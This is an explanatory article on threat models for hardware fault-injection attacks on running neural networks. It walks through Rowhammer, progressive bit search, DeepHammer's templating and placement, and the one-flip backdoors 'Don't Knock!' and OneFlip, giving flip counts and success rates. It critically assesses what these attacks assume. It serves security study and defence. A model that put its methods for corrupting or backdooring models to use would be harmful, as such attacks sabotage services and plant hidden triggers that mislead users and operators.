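# Threat models for fault-injection attacks on deployed machine-learning systems

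## What a fault attack on a running model assumes

A fault-injection attack on a machine-learning system changes a trained model while it runs by causing an error in the hardware that stores or computes it, such as a changed bit in memory or a skipped instruction. It differs from data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a sound model. The developer may have trained the model properly and shipped a clean file, since the damage occurs afterwards.

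A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, each stored as a short string of bits. Changing one of these bits usually has little effect, but changing the right few can reduce an image classifier to guessing. Whether an attacker could do this to a particular deployment depends on what they can reach, what they know and what they want, which a threat model specifies. The same collapse in accuracy is much more serious if the attacker needs only an ordinary account on a shared server than if they need the chip in a laboratory.

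### Where the weights sit

A deployed model usually exists in several copies, one of which is a file in storage. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models inside protected virtual machines, describes a set-up in which this file stays encrypted outside the protected machine. When the service starts, a program reads the weights into main memory, which is made of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. If a graphics processor (GPU) does the arithmetic, the program also copies the weights into the GPU's own, separate DRAM. During each calculation, small blocks of weights pass through fast memory on the processor chip, known as SRAM or cache. Flipping a bit in main memory does not alter a copy already in GPU memory, so the effect of an attack depends on which copies it can reach.

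The usual integrity check covers only the file. When NVIDIA signs a model, it lists every file with a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and then signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes before loading it and detect a file that somebody swapped or edited on the way. If a bit changes in memory an hour after loading, the check still passes because the file on disk hasn't changed. Measured boot, which records the software a machine starts with, also misses a later flip in the weights because the flip doesn't change that record.

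Reloading the model from disk normally removes the fault, but the operating system may instead reuse a damaged copy cached in memory. A busy server may also keep the same copy loaded for weeks.

An attacker can also reach the running copy without causing memory faults. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that many layers of a server govern a running model's state, including the software, the firmware, the circuits that manage memory, the small processors that administer the machine, and its input and output devices. Eclypsium sells protection for this infrastructure and so has an interest in the warning, but each of those parts can still access the weights after the file check has finished.

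### One flip, worked through

The effect of a single bit flip depends on how the computer stores the number. A common format for weights is 16-bit floating point, which uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. The exponent is a power of two, used like the power of ten in scientific notation, and the computer adds 15 to it before storing it.

In the 16-bit half-precision format (FP16), a weight of 0.01 is roughly 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so its stored exponent is −7 + 15 = 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the leftmost of those five bits changes the stored exponent to 11000, or 24, and the weight to 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655. This single flip multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A neuron adds up many inputs, each multiplied by its weight, so a weight of 655 will dominate the sum when the other weights are around 0.01. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the exponent has eight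 bits and the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

The direction of the flip also matters. Every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights are far smaller than that. A fault that can only turn a 1 into a 0 cannot change that bit in these weights.

A quantised model stores its weights as small integers, which limits how far one bit flip can move a weight. In an 8-bit integer weight, the bits stand for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the computer multiplies their total by a step size that the whole layer shares. One flip therefore moves the weight by at most 128 steps. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, one step is 0.5 ÷ 127, or about 0.004, and a weight of 0.01 is stored as the integer 3. Flipping the top bit gives 3 − 128 = −125, a weight of about −0.49. This is a large change for that weight, but the new value is no larger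 in magnitude than the layer's largest weight.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, tested bit flips on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They simulated the flips by editing bits in software rather than causing physical hardware faults. One flip in the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen floating-point weight could wreck the model. Quantisation protects well against accidental flips but much less well against an attacker who knows which bits to flip. In the quantised version, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by only 0.6%, but 13 flips out of 93 million bits, chosen by a search that used the weights, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%.

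Quantisation protects a model only partly, because quantised models are rarely quantised throughout. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that common software keeps a few small groups of numbers, such as the biases added to each neuron's sum, at high precision. In the paper's version of ResNet-18, a single random bit flip in one of these groups lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop from a flip in the 8-bit weights was zero.

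### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Most of this literature focuses on Rowhammer, because an attacker can carry it out with software alone. Rowhammer exploits the design of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read anything in a row, the chip must first activate the whole row. The charge leaks over time, so the chip also refreshes each row by reading it and writing the same bits back at full strength. DDR4, a generation of memory still common in servers, refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds.

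Activating a memory row slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their cells leak charge faster. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates rows of its own memory so rapidly that a cell in a neighbouring row loses enough charge before its next refresh to read as the opposite value. Refresh does not repair the error because the chip writes back the value it just read, so the wrong bit stays until a program overwrites it. The attacking program never accesses the victim's memory directly, so the operating system's access rules do not stop it.

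Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and each of these has a fixed place on its chip and flips in one direction only. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 Hynix server memory modules and caused flips in all of them on a laboratory rig, and in 24 of them on a server with its error correction switched off. The positions of the flips differed from module to module, so an attacker cannot use a map of one module to find the flippable cells in another. To change a weight, the attacker must first find flippable cells by hammering their own memory, which is known as templating, and then get the operating system to store the victim's data on memory with known flippable cells, which is known as placement.

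Flipping specific bits is difficult because a flippable memory cell can only change data at its own position in a page. Operating systems commonly allocate memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, or 32,768 bits. Abumandour and colleagues class memory with 0.01 flippable cells per million bits as having ultra-low vulnerability, and eight gigabytes of it would contain about 690 such cells. To flip one chosen bit, the attacker needs a cell at the right one of 32,768 positions that flips in the right one of two directions. If the cells are scattered evenly, the chance that any of the 690 fits is about 1%, and the chance of flipping 13 chosen bits together is practically zero. With one flippable cell per million bits, the chance rises to about 65% for one bit but is still below 1% for all 13. The odds are much better for an attacker who can choose among many damaging bits to match the flippable cells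 available.

### What stands in the way: TRR and ECC

Since DDR4, memory makers have built a defence against Rowhammer, called target row refresh (TRR), into their chips. Circuits in the chip watch for rows that receive too many activations and refresh the neighbouring rows before a cell can flip. A bank, the unit within which rows share circuitry, has tens of thousands of rows, but *Loaded Dice* (2026), a proposal for a better defence, puts the usual TRR tracker at 4 to 28 entries per bank. The tracker in the Hynix modules that Kamadan and colleagues examined held one entry. Attackers can design activation patterns that overload or mislead the tracker, and *PVAC* (2026), another proposed defence, still lists TRR as vulnerable to them.

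DDR5, the newer generation, is harder to attack with Rowhammer but still vulnerable. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, found that its TRR has considerably fewer blind spots than DDR4's. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes how the team still used Rowhammer to raise its own privileges on an ordinary desktop computer with DDR5 memory. Google has backed a standard called PRAC, under which the chip counts the activations of every row instead of inferring which ones to monitor. The DDR5 systems that Google describes do not yet have it.

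Error-correcting code (ECC) lets cells flip and then tries to repair the result. The memory stores extra bits alongside each small block of data, and in the standard scheme these are enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. Server memory generally has ECC and home computers often do not. Engineers designed it for stray errors, which seldom strike the same block twice, but an attacker can aim for several flips in one block. On two generations of Intel servers, Kamadan and colleagues found that two flips in a block could often trigger a wrong repair, and that four could go undetected. With TRR and ECC both on, they needed about two and a half hours to produce flips that survived correction without crashing the machine.

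These servers shut down when they detect an error they cannot repair, so an imprecise attack takes the service offline without changing the model. ECC therefore hinders precise attacks much more than it hinders sabotage.

### Four questions to ask of an attack

Any claim that someone can alter a running model rests on answers about access, knowledge, the fault itself and the goal.

The first assumption is the attacker's access, which determines who could carry out the attack. An attacker with the least access runs an unprivileged process, a program with ordinary user rights, on the same machine as the model. A more privileged attacker has root access, which is full control of the operating system, or controls the firmware beneath it. Root access normally lets an attacker overwrite the weights directly, so they would have reason to use hardware faults only if some barrier remained that root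 access does not remove, or if they wanted to stay hidden. Other attackers have physical access to the device, which is realistic for a camera or a car but much less so for a rack in a guarded data centre. Others tamper with a component in the supply chain before the owner receives it.

Fault attacks differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and every weight, and can calculate in advance which bits will do the most harm if corrupted. An architecture-only attacker knows the layers and their shapes but not the weights. Some attacks need no knowledge of the model. The white-box assumption is plausible when a company downloads a model with openly published weights and runs it unchanged. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own data, changes the weights and can make a prepared list of bits useless.

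A threat model should specify how precisely the attacker can place the fault, whether the fault can be repeated, and how long it lasts. A Rowhammer bit flip in a stored weight affects every later answer until something overwrites that memory. A brief disturbance of the processor's voltage may corrupt one calculation and leave the weights intact, in which case the attacker has to time it to the input they are targeting.

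Ruining a model's accuracy is the easiest goal for an attacker, but it is also the attack an operator is most likely to notice and fix with a restart. Making the model give a chosen wrong answer to chosen inputs is harder, because its other answers have to stay normal. Planting a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger the attacker has picked, is harder for the same reason.

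### The threat model most papers adopt

The literature has a default set of assumptions, which *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), a paper on defences, calls "the conventional threat model". In it, "the attacker is an unprivileged user who shares the same physical machine" with the model and can flip bits in the victim's data and code in DRAM through techniques like Rowhammer. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights, gradients and training data, because the victim may be using a popular open-source model. Gradients measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each weight, which helps the attacker choose which bits to flip. *TFL* (2026), which presents an attack on language models, makes nearly the same assumptions.

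Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) consider a wider range of attacks in *BARE-AI*, another defence paper. Their attacker corrupts weights in "off-chip DRAM or on-chip SRAM or cache", and the mechanisms they call realistic include Rowhammer, voltage and clock glitches, lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The resulting errors may be single bit flips, clusters or bursts, "patterns that can evade simple error correcting codes".

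| Paper | Access | Knowledge | Fault | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Unprivileged user on the same machine | Architecture, weights, gradients, training data | Flips in weights or program code in DRAM | Ruined accuracy or chosen errors |
| *TFL* | Same machine | Architecture and weights | Typically under 50 flips in main memory | False answers to chosen prompts |
| Rahaman and colleagues | Varies with the mechanism | Enough to search for sensitive bits | Single flips, clusters or bursts | Severe or targeted errors |
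| Abumandour and colleagues | Unprivileged process on the same machine | Architecture only | Any flip in certain small groups of numbers | Ruined accuracy |

Assuming a strong attacker makes sense in a paper about defences, because a protection that holds against someone who knows everything will also hold against someone who knows less. But the assumption is a poor guide to what attackers can do today. The list in *BARE-AI* includes both a person who rents a virtual machine and one who aims a laser at the bare chip, and very few deployments face a realistic threat from both.

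Papers usually accept several parts of the default threat model without demonstrating them. One is that the attacker already shares a machine with the victim, which is impossible if the victim rents the whole server. Another is that the weights are in main memory, as in *TFL*. Large language models commonly run from GPU memory, so flips in the host's DRAM would miss the working copy. Abumandour and colleagues identify three more assumptions: that the attacker has the exact weights and some test data, that every chosen bit will flip, and that the weights stay fixed after the attacker has picked the bits. Their attack drops all three, but it still relies on earlier work to show that an attacker can get onto the same machine and work out the model's architecture.

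The most important assumption is that every chosen bit will flip, and it dates from the start of this line of research. Rakin and colleagues wrote that the flips "could be conducted through well-known Row-Hammer attack" and described their main contribution as the method for finding the bits. Their 13 flips show how fragile the model is, but not that any memory module has 13 flippable cells in the right places or that an attacker could get the weights onto them.

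## DeepHammer on a shared server, with every weight known

Rakin and colleagues only simulated the bit flips in their 2019 Bit-Flip Attack. A year later, two of them joined Fan Yao to try the same kind of attack on real memory chips, calling the result DeepHammer. It ran on a processor and memory that were already old in 2020. Later papers still use its threat model, including parts that nobody tested at the time.

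### Progressive bit search

The Bit-Flip Attack has to find a handful of harmful bits among tens of millions. Trying every combination is impossible, so Rakin and colleagues devised progressive bit search, which picks one bit at a time. The search looks for flips that raise the loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the wanted ones. It finds them using the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights and lower the loss.

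For a quantised model, the gradient for a single bit follows from the gradient for its weight. In an 8-bit weight w with step size Δ, changing the second-highest bit, b₆, from 0 to 1 adds 64Δ, so the slope of the loss L for that bit is

∂L/∂b₆ = 64Δ × ∂L/∂w.

A flip is promising if the slope of the loss is steep and the flip would increase the loss, which means turning a 0 into a 1 where the slope is positive or a 1 into a 0 where it is negative.

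In each round, the search tries one flip in every layer. It flips the bit with the largest gradient, measures the loss on a small batch of inputs, and restores the bit. It then permanently applies the flip that raised the loss most, and the next round starts from the damaged model with fresh gradients. The search has to measure the loss because gradients predict the effect of small changes, and flipping a high bit changes a weight by a large amount.

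The attacker needs some inputs for this but not their correct labels, because the clean model's predictions serve as the reference. Rakin and colleagues used 128 images for models trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) and 256 for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Using just 16 images weakened the attack only slightly.

In simulation, 13 bit flips reduced ResNet-18 to chance accuracy, and the larger ResNet-50 needed only 11, out of 204 million bits. These are medians of five runs, and individual runs could vary widely; one smaller network needed anywhere from 8 to 31 flips. Errors near the input did more harm because they grew as they passed through later layers. In the classifier VGG-16, 20 flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at about 85%.

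### From a list of bits to real memory

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) described the earlier assumption that any bit can flip as "not practical in realistic settings". Their attack also aims to reduce a quantised classifier to guessing, but it starts from the bits that can flip in the memory being attacked. The attacker does the templating and the search in advance, then the placement and hammering on the victim's machine.

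The attacker's program first maps the flippable cells in its own memory, a step called templating. On the test machine, this took about five hours for each of the 16 banks and found 35,000 to 47,000 flippable cells per bank, or roughly 600,000 in total. The attacker therefore had, on average, about nine cells for every combination of position in a page and direction of flip. Memory this weak makes the rest of the attack much easier.

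**Search.** DeepHammer then runs a version of progressive bit search that uses the template. It considers the most damaging bits first and skips any bit that no cell matches in both position and flip direction. It takes at most one bit from each page, because a single piece of memory would rarely have matching cells for two. A search takes about two minutes. Most models have several workable lists of bits, so the attacker can try another if one does not fit.

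Limiting the search to flippable bits roughly doubled the number of flips the attack needed. It took 24 flips for ResNet-18, 23 for ResNet-34 and 23 for ResNet-50, compared with 13, 11 and 11 in the 2019 simulations.

**Placement.** Linux normally keeps one copy of a file's pages in memory and shares it among the programs that map the file, so a program with permission only to read the model file can share the physical copy that the victim's service uses. Linux also tends to reuse the most recently freed memory first. The attacker frees pages that contain suitable cells just before Linux loads the model, so Linux puts the model's pages there. To have enough suitable pages, the attacker had to hold about 12% of the machine's memory for a short time.

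**Hammering.** The attacker needs to flip only the targeted bits, because Yao and colleagues found that extra flips partly undid the loss of accuracy. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two flippable cells. Yao and colleagues avoided unwanted flips by choosing the data in the neighbouring rows to suit the contents of the victim's row. The attacker therefore needs to know the weights for the hammering as well as for the search.

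Each time the server reboots, the memory controller scrambles data with a new random seed, which can reverse the direction in which a cell appears to flip. The locations of the vulnerable cells don't change, so the attacker only has to recheck the cells already found.

### What the attack achieved

The victim service ran on an Intel Core i7-3770, a desktop processor from 2012, with one or two 4-gigabyte modules of DDR3 memory, the generation before DDR4. The researchers trained the models on a GPU but ran them on the processor, so the weights were in main memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering 11 network designs for recognising images or spoken commands. The attack needed between 2 and 24 bit flips in each case.

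| Model | Data | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 2 | 72.0% | 0.19% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 84.4% | 10.5% | 10% |
| VGG-11 | Spoken commands | 5 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 93.2% | 10.8% | 10% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 90.7% | 10.9% | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 24 | 69.5% | 0.19% | 0.1% |

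The table gives each model's accuracy if all the listed bits flip. For VGG-16, Yao and colleagues also reported three complete attacks with physical flips, using lists of 13, 18 and 20 bits. The hammering took 66, 82 and 96 seconds, and accuracy ended between 10.7% and 10.9%. Across all 12 combinations, rechecking the template and hammering took less than ten minutes. That time excludes the original templating, which at five hours per bank would take more than three days for a whole module.

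The damaged models put almost every input into one class instead of answering at random, so an operator could easily notice the failure. An attacker could choose the class by running the search on images from it. After 18 flips, ResNet-20 assigned 99.63% of test images to a class the researchers had picked.

Because the memory they tested was so prone to bit flips, the researchers repeated the search with random samples of its flippable cells. With 1% of the cells, about 6,000, the attack still worked on AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16, but ResNet-20 kept an accuracy of 15.75%. With 0.1%, only AlexNet and VGG-11 fell to the accuracy of random guessing. Small models are harder to attack on memory that is less prone to flips, because they give the attacker fewer damaging bits to match with flippable cells. ResNet-20 fills only about 66 pages of memory, compared with nearly 15,000 for AlexNet.

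In 2026, Abumandour and colleagues tested both attacks under harsher conditions, simulating a gigabyte of templated memory with 0.01 flippable cells per million bits, or about 86 cells. Neither attack reduced any of six models to guessing. The 2019 attack failed even on memory with far more flippable cells, because it chooses which bits to flip before checking the template, and few of those bits can flip. DeepHammer did flip bits in the memory with only 86 flippable cells, but the flips did too little damage. The result is compatible with Yao and colleagues' successes on large models, since the largest of these six had 23.5 million weights, against 61 million for AlexNet and 132 million for VGG-11.

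### What the researchers tested and what they assumed

| Assumption | Status in DeepHammer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker runs a program on the victim's machine | Taken as given | The researchers ran both programs on their own computer |
| The attacker controls rows next to the victim's, in the same banks | Demonstrated | Physical attack, using a map of memory addresses from earlier research |
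| The chosen bits flip | Demonstrated | Physical attack on very weak DDR3 |
| No effective ECC | Taken as given | The test processor does not support ECC |
| The attacker can read the model file | Taken as given | Part of the stated threat model |
| The attacker knows every weight | Taken as given | Many services use public models, and private weights can leak |
| The weights have not changed since the search | Taken as given | The tests used fixed models |
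| The attacker has a small set of test data | Taken as given | The tests used standard public datasets |

Anyone who can read the model file has the weights, so assuming read access is effectively the same as assuming knowledge of the weights. On a server with many users, the owner can block both with an ordinary file permission. The assumption is more reasonable where several services load public models from a shared folder. Five of the 12 tests used ImageNet models that anyone could download from the makers of PyTorch, a common machine-learning toolkit.

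An attacker with access to the weight file cannot use it to control where the weights sit in physical memory if the service keeps its own copy of them. The PyTorch programs that Abumandour and colleagues attacked did this by loading their models into private memory.

Fine-tuning is another obstacle. In Abumandour and colleagues' tests, 50 passes of fine-tuning changed up to 40% of the 8-bit weights. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that full knowledge of the weights would not always be realistic and left attacks without it to future work. Needing test data is a much smaller obstacle, because the search requires few images and no labels.

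### What sharing a machine means

In DeepHammer, the attacker and the victim share an operating system as well as a machine. The same running copy of Linux manages both the shared copy of the model file and the list of recently freed memory. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so this placement method does not work between customers even when their data sits on the same memory chips. The closest real settings are a university server with many accounts, or a host running several containers, which are isolated software packages that share the host's operating system. In both cases, the attacker would still need to read the model file.

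Later attacks have changed these requirements without removing them. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues can steer where a victim's private memory is placed, but the attacker has to run on the same processor core as the victim while the model loads.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) kept the shared file and showed that this kind of placement still works on a DDR4 desktop. The attacker first had to force the model's pages out of memory, and paused the victim's program twice during the attack. Linux does not normally let one ordinary user pause another user's program, so this attacker needs more than a separate account.

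Cloud isolation has also improved since 2020. Customers can now rent protected virtual machines of the kind NVIDIA's guide describes, in which the processor encrypts memory. Because it encrypts in blocks, a flipped bit garbles a whole block on decryption, and the attacker can no longer choose a weight's new value. Abumandour and colleagues expect Citadel and ZebRAM, two proposed designs that keep different programs' data physically apart, to stop Rowhammer between processes. Citadel uses 7.2% more memory on average, and ZebRAM up to 50% more.

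The move to GPUs has probably done more than any of this to make DeepHammer outdated. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes GPUs as the predominant hardware for running models, and DeepHammer cannot reach weights stored in a separate GPU's own memory. DeepHammer remains relevant to models that run on the CPU, but these are often small, and small models were the hardest for it to attack on memory that resists bit flips.

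### The objection from 2021 and the attackers' answer

A year after DeepHammer, *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) argued that real Rowhammer attacks were "far behind from a proof-of-concept exploit performed in a research lab". According to the paper, bits in some memory chips do not flip at all, and the attacker must prepare exhaustively because the physical layout varies between manufacturers and even between models. Some layouts also require hammering more rows. The paper noted that manufacturers had added ECC, TRR and faster refresh, and that newer magnetic memory might replace DRAM. It also noted that most flips turn a 1 into a 0, so a designer could store the weights so that these flips do no harm. AI chips with large on-chip buffers, it added, leave weights in DRAM too briefly for an attacker to hammer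 them.

Sadi and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, which alters the program that runs the model so that it adds a disruptive pattern to every image. In their experiment, the alteration needed root access, whereas DeepHammer runs as an unprivileged process. Their objections to DeepHammer can be valid despite their interest in the comparison, but some are more convincing today than others.

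Their point about preparation holds up, because DeepHammer's template took days and applied to one module. Their argument from the direction of flips looks weaker, because Abumandour and colleagues counted 10,113 cells that flipped from 0 to 1 and 9,975 that flipped from 1 to 0 on a server with DDR4. The point about buffers applies more to specialised chips than to ordinary processors, whose caches are too small for a model like VGG-16. DRAM is still the standard main memory.

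Yao and colleagues anticipated the objection that ECC and TRR would prevent bit flips. They argued that other researchers had already caused flips despite these defences, though Yao's team had not done so itself. *TFL* repeats the argument in 2026 and dismisses both defences as "only heuristic and partial protection".

Later work directly supports this answer for TRR. Abumandour and colleagues ran their own attack on DDR4 modules with TRR in 24 to 32 seconds, less time than DeepHammer took on DDR3.

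DDR5 makes the attack even harder. It refreshes its rows every 32 milliseconds instead of 64, according to *Thunderhammer* (2025), so an attacker has half as long to cause a flip. The Phoenix attack still succeeded on DDR5. GCVE (2025), a public register of vulnerabilities, lists SK Hynix modules made from 2021 to 2024 as affected, but the researchers tested only 15 modules on one AMD platform.

ECC is a more serious obstacle to DeepHammer. To get past the correction, the attacker would have to flip further bits in the same small block as each target bit, for as many as 24 targets, without once triggering a shutdown. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that even the preparatory templating causes errors that ECC detects and Linux logs, so an operator might catch the attacker before any weight has changed.

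## Rowhammer backdoors tested against real memory chips

DeepHammer made the models it attacked put almost every image into one class, which an operator would soon notice. A model with a backdoor is meant to behave normally until an input contains the trigger, such as a small patterned square in the corner of a photograph. Researchers therefore report both the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model puts in the class the attacker chose.

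A backdoor also depends more on the memory chip. The trigger may do nothing if one of the planned flips fails, and the model's answers to ordinary inputs may get worse if extra bits flip. Three attacks published between 2021 and 2026 dealt with this problem in different ways, all assuming an attacker much like DeepHammer's.

### "Don't Knock!" and the one-flip-per-page rule

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) first measured how many memory cells they could flip. After searching 128 megabytes of DDR3 for 94 minutes (a step called templating), they found 381,962 flippable cells, or 0.036% of the total. They also compared 20 chips, using an earlier team's data for 14 of them. The average ranged from 1.05 to 109 flips per page, so an attack that works on one chip may fail on another.

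They then estimated the odds of finding a suitable place for the model's data in a frame, which is a page-sized slot of physical memory. In 128 megabytes, there would almost certainly be a frame with a flippable cell in the right place for one chosen bit. The chance of finding a frame that suited two chosen bits in the same page was 3%, and for three bits it was 0.003%.

Even these odds overstate the attacker's chances, because the estimate assumes 34 flippable cells per frame, when the tested memory averaged about 12, and ignores the direction in which each cell flips. After correcting for both, the chance of finding a match for two bits is well under 1%, while a match for one bit remains almost certain.

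Earlier backdoor designs had ignored this limit. One, TBT, concentrated its changes in the model's last layer, which in ResNet-20 fits in a single memory page. Its 44 bit flips gave a 95.4% success rate in simulation. When Tol and colleagues kept only the flips that their memory chips could produce, one flip was left and the success rate fell to 4.7%.

Their own method allows at most one flip in each page of the model. It divides the weights into as many groups as there are flips, with at least a full page in each group, and picks the weight with the steepest gradient in each. It then trains only those weights while adjusting the trigger. Training can change several bits of a weight, so the method periodically keeps only the highest bit that changed. For example, if training turns 1101 into 1010, the last three bits change, and the method keeps only the first change, which gives 1001. Further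 training partly repairs the damage from this rounding.

On DDR4 memory, flipping ten targeted bits out of the 2.2 million in a quantised ResNet-20 produced a backdoor with a 92.7% success rate on CIFAR-10, while the model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.0%. Larger models needed more flips: 99 for ResNet-18 and 1,475 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.9%.

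The rule also limits attacks on small models, because an attacker cannot flip more bits than the model has pages. A version of ResNet-32 with one-bit weights filled only 65 pages, and 65 flips were too few to plant the backdoor. Using one-bit weights for this protection makes the model less accurate.

The count of ten flips excludes unintended ones. Even with a gentler hammering pattern, each target page had about four extra flips, which would add about 40 across ten pages. The researchers still reported a match score of 99.99%, because their formula divides the extra flips by all 32,768 bits in a page. They argued that stray flips do little harm to a quantised model. Accuracy and the attack's success rate were both about two percentage points lower on the hardware than in simulation.

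### OneFlip: choosing the weight first and the trigger second

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of targeted bit flips to one. Its attack, OneFlip, works on full-precision models, which store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. The flip is in the last layer, and the attack relies on a trigger in the input to produce the attacker's chosen output.

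The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying the previous layer's outputs by weights and adding up the results. OneFlip increases one weight, which connects one neuron to the attacker's class. In the paper's example, the weight rises from 0.75 to 1.5. If the neuron normally outputs 0.1, the class's score goes up by only 0.075, too little to change most answers. The attacker then designs a trigger that makes the same neuron output 10. The neuron now adds 15 to the score, which is usually enough for the class to win.

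The attacker has to choose the bit carefully. This format adds 127 to the exponent and stores the result in eight bits. The weight 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the last of these bits gives 01111111 and doubles the weight to 1.5, while flipping the first would raise it to about 2.5 × 10³⁸ and ruin the model.

OneFlip considers only positive weights whose exponent starts with 0 and has exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 produces a weight between 1 and 2, which is large for a trained model but not ruinous. For example, a weight of 0.1 has the exponent 01111011, so the flip changes it to 1.6. A weight of 0.2 is excluded because its exponent, 01111100, has two zeros after the first.

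The attacker tries each candidate flip on a copy of the model and discards any that lowers accuracy by more than 0.1%. For each remaining neuron, gradient descent then finds a faint trigger pattern that raises the neuron's output. Many earlier attacks chose the trigger first and then searched for bits to match it. Li and colleagues used 1,024 clean images for this process, which took 24 minutes for their CIFAR-10 model and three days for ImageNet.

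| Data | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16, a vision transformer | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

A control test confirmed that the attack needs both the trigger and the bit flip. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time. The flip alone put 10% of images in the target class, the share expected with ten classes.

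*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, a companion paper from the ICCV computer-vision conference, presents a similar attack called SoleFlip. It reports an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of accuracy.

Both papers report the same templating results: 22,918 flippable cells on two machines, of which 11,660 flip from 0 to 1. The flips recurred after a reboot. The companion paper's supplement describes the attack as practical because it only has to align the target bit with "any 0 → 1 flippable cell". This understates the difficulty, because the cell has to be at the same position in its page as the target bit. With 11,660 cells spread over 32,768 positions, the chance of a match for one fixed bit is about 30%, and it is lower on either machine alone.

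OneFlip gets around this mainly by having many bits to choose from. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 model had 789 weights with a suitable exponent, including at least 69 for each class. The attacker can therefore look for a weight they can change using the bit flips possible in the available memory.

Li and colleagues also tested whether further training would defeat the attack. After five extra passes over the CIFAR-10 training data, average success fell to about 13%, close to what the trigger achieved alone. The best combination of weight and trigger still reached 99.9%, but this test let the attacker try the other lower exponent bits of the same weight one after another. They reason that this is feasible because the bits are next to each other in memory. With Rowhammer, however, each bit would need its own flippable memory cell in exactly the right position.

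The researchers concluded that "the practical risk remains low", because many companies keep their models confidential and getting onto the same machine may be difficult.

### Matching a list of bits to a memory module

A short calculation shows why the number of flips is a poor measure of difficulty. Sixteen gigabytes of memory contain 4,194,304 frames of 32,768 bits each. If a fraction p of the cells can flip, and half of those flip in the needed direction, the expected number of frames that can flip one exact bit is

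4,194,304 × p ÷ 2.

Abumandour and colleagues simulated rates as low as 0.01 flippable cells per million. At that rate, the expected number of suitable frames in the whole machine is about 0.02, so the attacker would almost certainly find none.

An attack is much more likely to succeed if it can flip any bit in the page. The same memory has about 1,370 flippable cells, and about half of them would hold a bit value that can be flipped, which gives about 690 usable frames. An attack that can use any bit in a target area can therefore work on memory where one that needs an exact list of bits fails.

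Most of the DDR4 memory in these experiments was far more vulnerable. Abumandour and colleagues measured 37.4 flippable cells per million on their own server. The table shows the calculation for both of their rates and for an illustrative rate of 550,000 flippable cells per gigabyte. The calculation assumes that the cells are scattered evenly and that the attacker can use all 16 gigabytes.

| Flippable cells per million | Frames that can flip one exact bit | Ten exact bits on ten pages | Two exact bits on one page |
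|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Practically impossible | About 1 in 10 billion |
| 37.4 | 78 | Almost certain | 0.15% |
| 64 (550,000 per gigabyte) | About 130 | Almost certain | 0.4% |

On ordinary vulnerable DDR4, ten flips on ten pages are therefore much easier to match than two flips on one page. TBT's 44 flips were unrealistic mainly because too many of them shared a page. The 1,475 flips that Tol and colleagues used on ResNet-50 were easier to match because each was on a different page. The attacker still had to place and hammer all those pages.

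An attack that needs only one flip can still be difficult. On the most resistant memory in the table, an attacker who needs one fixed bit will fail about 98% of the time. An attacker who can choose among 69 bits, as OneFlip can for its least favourable CIFAR-10 class, has up to about a 75% chance of a match. The true figure would be lower, because some of those 69 weights will fail the later tests of accuracy and trigger strength. Anyone who claims that an attack "needs only one flip" should therefore also state how many different bits would work.

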